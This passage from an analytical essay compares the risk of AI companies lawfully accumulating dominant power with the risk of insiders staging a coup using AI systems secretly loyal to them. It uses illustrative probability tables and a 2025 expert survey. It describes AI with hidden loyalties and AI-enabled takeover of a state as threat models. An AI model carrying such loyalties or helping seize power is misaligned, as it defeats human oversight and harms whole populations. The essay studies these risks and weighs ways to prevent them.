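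The effect of multiplying the odds by ten depends on the starting probability. If a company has a 0.1% chance of taking over without secret loyalties, multiplying the odds by ten raises it to only about 1%. If it starts at 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by ten gives 10 to 19, or 34%. The commenter was not very confident and, after a correction, accepted that the much more capable AI in the story would probably succeed. The commenter also said that a 10% chance of takeover without secret loyalties would be alarming enough on its own.

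If the commenter's starting odds are right, lawful accumulation will rarely end in one-man rule unless somebody also does something hidden or illegal. But it could still leave a few companies far too powerful, and it could make the hidden or illegal step much more likely to work.

### How the slow route could lead to a coup

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that one company lawfully reaches a dominant position. The chance that insiders then carry out a successful coup is 8% if this happens and 0.5% if it doesn't.

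| | Chance of this situation | Chance of a coup in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company is dominant | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| No company is dominant | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.0% |

Four-fifths of the coup risk comes through the slow route. Preventing dominance would remove only three-quarters of the total coup risk, cutting it from 2% to 0.5%, because insiders would still have a 0.5% chance of succeeding without dominance.

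Preventing dominance would remove 1.5 percentage points of coup risk, which scores 0.015 at a severity of 1. Adding that to the slow route's own harm raises its score from 0.015 to 0.030 if half of its own harm is lasting, and from 0.021 to 0.036 if 70% is. The coups that would happen anyway score only 0.005. The true gap would be a little smaller, because a few cases of lawful concentration would end in a coup and be counted twice. But the slow route now scores well above the remaining coups, even for someone who thinks its own harm is modest.

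There are good reasons to expect some link of this kind. A dominant company may already supply the army, its competitors may be too weak to expose or resist it, and officials may depend on its advice. 80,000 Hours thinks that concentrated wealth, seizures of power and public confusion would reinforce one another. Wealth buys the influence that makes a power grab possible, and a successful grab brings more wealth and control over what people hear.

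The link between dominance and coups may be weaker than the figures of 8% and 0.5% suggest. Very rapid progress in AI could make both more likely. If so, preventing dominance would reduce the coup risk by less than the table implies. A company that already gets what it wants also has little reason to risk a coup, as OpenBrain's chief executive decided.

A company might have more reason to attempt a coup if it was about to lose its position. OpenBrain's chief executive acts because he expects the government to take control away from him. A government that ignored a company for ten years and then announced a breakup could provoke the coup it feared, especially if the company's systems already ran its defences. Acting while the company was still unable to fight back would be much safer.

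### What the experts think

Researchers disagree about which route matters most. Forethought's report and the AI Futures Project concentrate on people who deliberately seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's work on the "intelligence curse" put more weight on slow economic change. 80,000 Hours is especially worried about the combination of the two.

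80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on extreme concentration of power through AI, and their views are not independent. Hadshar worked on both the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem and the Forethought report, and the AI Futures Project drew heavily on that report for its story. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem.

Other people doubt both routes, because they expect AI to remain too weak or competitors to keep up. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI systems seemed likely to ignore instructions, people would use them less and a plotter would be afraid to rely on them. Someone who finds these points convincing has little reason to rank the two dangers.

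In the largest relevant survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their minds (the Delphi method). The experts compared 24 risks over the next five years, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

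| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |

Centralisation of power ranked fourth for severity, but the differences among the top risks are too small to mean much. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

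These results are good evidence that AI specialists take concentrated power seriously, but they don't show which route is worse, because the experts rated a single category. It covers the concentration of power and resources among owners of powerful AI, and the resulting inequality. That sounds more like the slow route than a coup, but it doesn't exclude coups.

The 18% is also not the chance of extreme concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, because Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion, about 0.1% of a year's world output, as a catastrophe. They also warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, may be more worried than other specialists, and rated the likelihood of risks only in their own fields.

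Experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive pressure by 58% and from dangerous capabilities by 44%, but from centralised power by only 39%. One participant called centralised power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are also well placed to profit from it. But each expert had to guess what the pragmatic efforts would be, so small differences between these percentages may not mean anything.

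### An ordinary oligopoly

The best argument against worrying more about the slow route than about a coup is that the slow route may usually end with a few large companies dominating an industry, charging too much and getting favourable treatment from politicians. This is bad, but democracies have lived with it many times and have often reversed it.

The Southern Pacific Railroad had enormous influence over California's politics for several decades. In 1910, voters elected Hiram Johnson as governor after he promised to drive the railway out of politics. The state then strengthened its regulation of railways and gave voters the power to propose laws and to reject laws the legislature had passed. California made these changes lawfully, and the company continued to run trains.

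If most lawful rises end like this, a severity of 0.3 is an average of two very different outcomes. Suppose one lawful rise in four ends in lasting, extreme concentration with a severity of 0.9, and the others end in an oligopoly with a severity of 0.1 that voters eventually undo. The average severity is still 0.3, and the lasting harm alone scores 0.0225, slightly more than the coup's 0.020. If only one rise in ten becomes extreme, that score falls to 0.009. The slow route deserves more concern in its own right only if more than about 22% of lawful rises end in lasting, extreme concentration.

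No past industry provides that percentage. The Southern Pacific needed workers, and California needed taxpayers and soldiers, so voters had more to bargain with than their votes. If AI removed that bargaining power, an oligopoly might last much longer than the railway's did. But removing it would require far more automation than exists today, and voters would have years to act before they lost it. Without strong evidence that AI will break the historical pattern, it seems reasonable to expect most lawful rises to stop at oligopoly.

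This argument is weaker against the concern that the slow route could lead to a coup. An AI oligopoly that supplied the army could make a coup easier, even if voters would otherwise have broken it up ten years later, whereas the railway had no comparable way to seize the state.

### What prevention can achieve

Even if the slow route is the greater danger, additional work may be better spent on preventing coups. Developers can train AI systems to obey the law, let outsiders test them for secret loyalties and tighten internal security. Only a few companies would have to take these steps, and hardly anyone could openly object to them. The AI Futures Project thinks that a suitably concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than making sure AI has safe goals.

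Preventing lawful dominance means using competition policy, taxes and purchasing rules against companies that have done nothing wrong. These measures would hurt some useful businesses, and the companies would lobby against them.

Suppose a given amount of effort could either halve the coup risk or make lawful concentration and dominance a tenth less likely. Halving the coup risk saves 0.010. Making the slow route a tenth less likely saves 0.0021 directly if 70% of its harm is lasting. It also cuts the chance of dominance from 20% to 18%, which lowers the coup risk from 2% to 1.85% and saves another 0.0015. The total is less than 0.004, so work on coups would come first. If the same effort could make the slow route a third less likely, it would save about 0.012, and work on the slow route would come first.

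Timing may matter more than either figure. A test for secret loyalties will still be useful in 2032, perhaps more so than now, but a limit on how much of a ministry one company may supply has to be in place before the ministry depends on that company. Barnett's judgement that company influence is reversible but dependence on AI is difficult to reverse supports this point. The slow route therefore deserves more attention now than its score alone would justify, even from people who mainly fear a coup.

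The slow route may also be easier to work on without doing harm. 80,000 Hours worries that public warnings about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble to seize power before rivals do. People can propose a rule that every ministry must keep a second supplier without accusing anyone of plotting. Applied to the army, the rule would also make a coup harder, because insiders at one company would have to deal with the other company's systems.
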